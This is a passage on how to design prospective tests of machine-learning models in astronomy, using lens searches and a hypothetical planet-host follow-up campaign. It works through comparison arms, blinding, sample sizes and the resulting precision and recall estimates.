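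The Euclid calibration field was also a prospective test in most respects, because the team kept it out of all training and the networks ranked its objects before people graded them. The results showed that the same score from different networks corresponded to different chances of being a lens, so Holloway and colleagues ignored the raw scores. For each network, they estimated the rank at which 8% of objects were lenses and sent volunteers everything above it, about 160,000 objects in the main search.

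A high success rate means little unless it is compared with the rate for targets that people chose without the model. If 40% of the model's choices succeed, but experienced scientists would also have reached 40%, the model has added nothing. The list of 44 planetary systems has no such comparison group. Astronomers could add one by picking similar stars from the same catalogue without looking at the forest's votes, then observing both sets for equally long.

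The people who judge the results should not know which arm a target came from, especially when success is partly a matter of opinion. Holloway and colleagues compared how 19 experts graded images from a shared set of 50 and found that some were much more generous than others. They corrected for this by estimating each expert's grading habits from the other experts' grades. Physical measurements are better than grades where possible. A survey with the 4MOST spectrograph, due to begin in late 2026, will measure the distances to both galaxies in each of 10,000 lenses. That will help show how often the experts' grades are right, but it can't find lenses that the search missed, because it will only observe known candidates.

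Most of the time and resources in a prospective test go to the comparison arm and the wait for results. To have an 80% chance of distinguishing a success rate of 30% from one of 15%, researchers need about 120 targets in each arm. The result applies only to the version of the model that made the predictions. If the team retrains the model halfway through, they need to count the results for each version separately.

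### A design for 100 follow-up targets

Suppose a model has scored 2,000 stars for the presence of a certain kind of planet, and 200 of them lie above its cut-off. An observatory can examine 100 stars thoroughly. The team could proceed as follows:

1. Publish all 2,000 scores, the cut-off and the definition of a find.
2. Draw 50 stars at random from the 200 above the cut-off. Drawing at random, instead of taking the top 50, makes the result apply to the whole group.
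3. Draw 30 stars at random from the 1,800 below the cut-off.
4. Ask experts who have not seen the scores to choose 20 stars from the full list.
5. Observe every star for the same length of time, and hide from the analysts how each one was chosen.
6. Inject artificial planets into each star's data to measure which planets the observations could have revealed.
7. Publish all 100 results.

If 15 of the 50 high-scoring stars have planets, the model's precision is 30%, with a 95% confidence interval from 18% to 45%. Each of these 15 stars represents four, so about 60 stars above the cut-off have planets. Each planet host found among the 30 low-scoring stars represents 60. The next table shows the model's recall for different numbers of hosts found among the low-scoring stars, assuming exactly 60 hosts above the cut-off.

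| Finds among the 30 low-scoring stars | Estimated hosts below the cut-off | Estimated recall | 95% range for recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 100% | 22% to 100% |
| 1 | 60 | 50% | 16% to 98% |
| 3 | 180 | 25% | 11% to 61% |
| 9 | 540 | 10% | 6% to 18% |

The campaign would almost certainly expose a model that does no better than chance. If 30% of the low-scoring stars had planets too, the team would expect to find planets around nine of the 30, and would have only about a 0.2% chance of finding them around two or fewer. If 10% of the low-scoring stars had planets, the team would have a 96% chance of finding at least one.

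Smaller failures could go unnoticed. If 2% of the low-scoring stars had planets, there would be 36 hosts below the cut-off, more than a third of all hosts, but the 30 observations would have only a 45% chance of including one. The sample would miss a type of host that makes up 1% of the low-scoring stars about three times in four.

The comparison with the experts would also be weak, because their arm would have only 20 stars. The team could tell that the model was better only if the experts did very badly. If the experts succeeded with 15% of their stars and the model with 30%, the team would usually miss the difference.

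The injections also help the team avoid counting a prediction as a failure when the observations of a star could not have revealed the planet. The team should record such results as unknown. But the injections can't show why a prediction was wrong, and the campaign would reveal nothing about stars outside the list of 2,000, such as binaries the team excluded at the start.

If the team used all 100 observations on stars above the cut-off, it would find about 30 planets. The design finds about 19, assuming that 15% of the experts' choices and 2% of the low-scoring stars succeed. A team with one small allocation of telescope time may reasonably refuse to give up 11 planets. The trade is better for several groups that use the same model and share their results. Three such campaigns on different stars would observe 90 low-scoring stars, and at the 2% rate the chance of catching at least one host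 among them would rise from 45% for one campaign to 84%.
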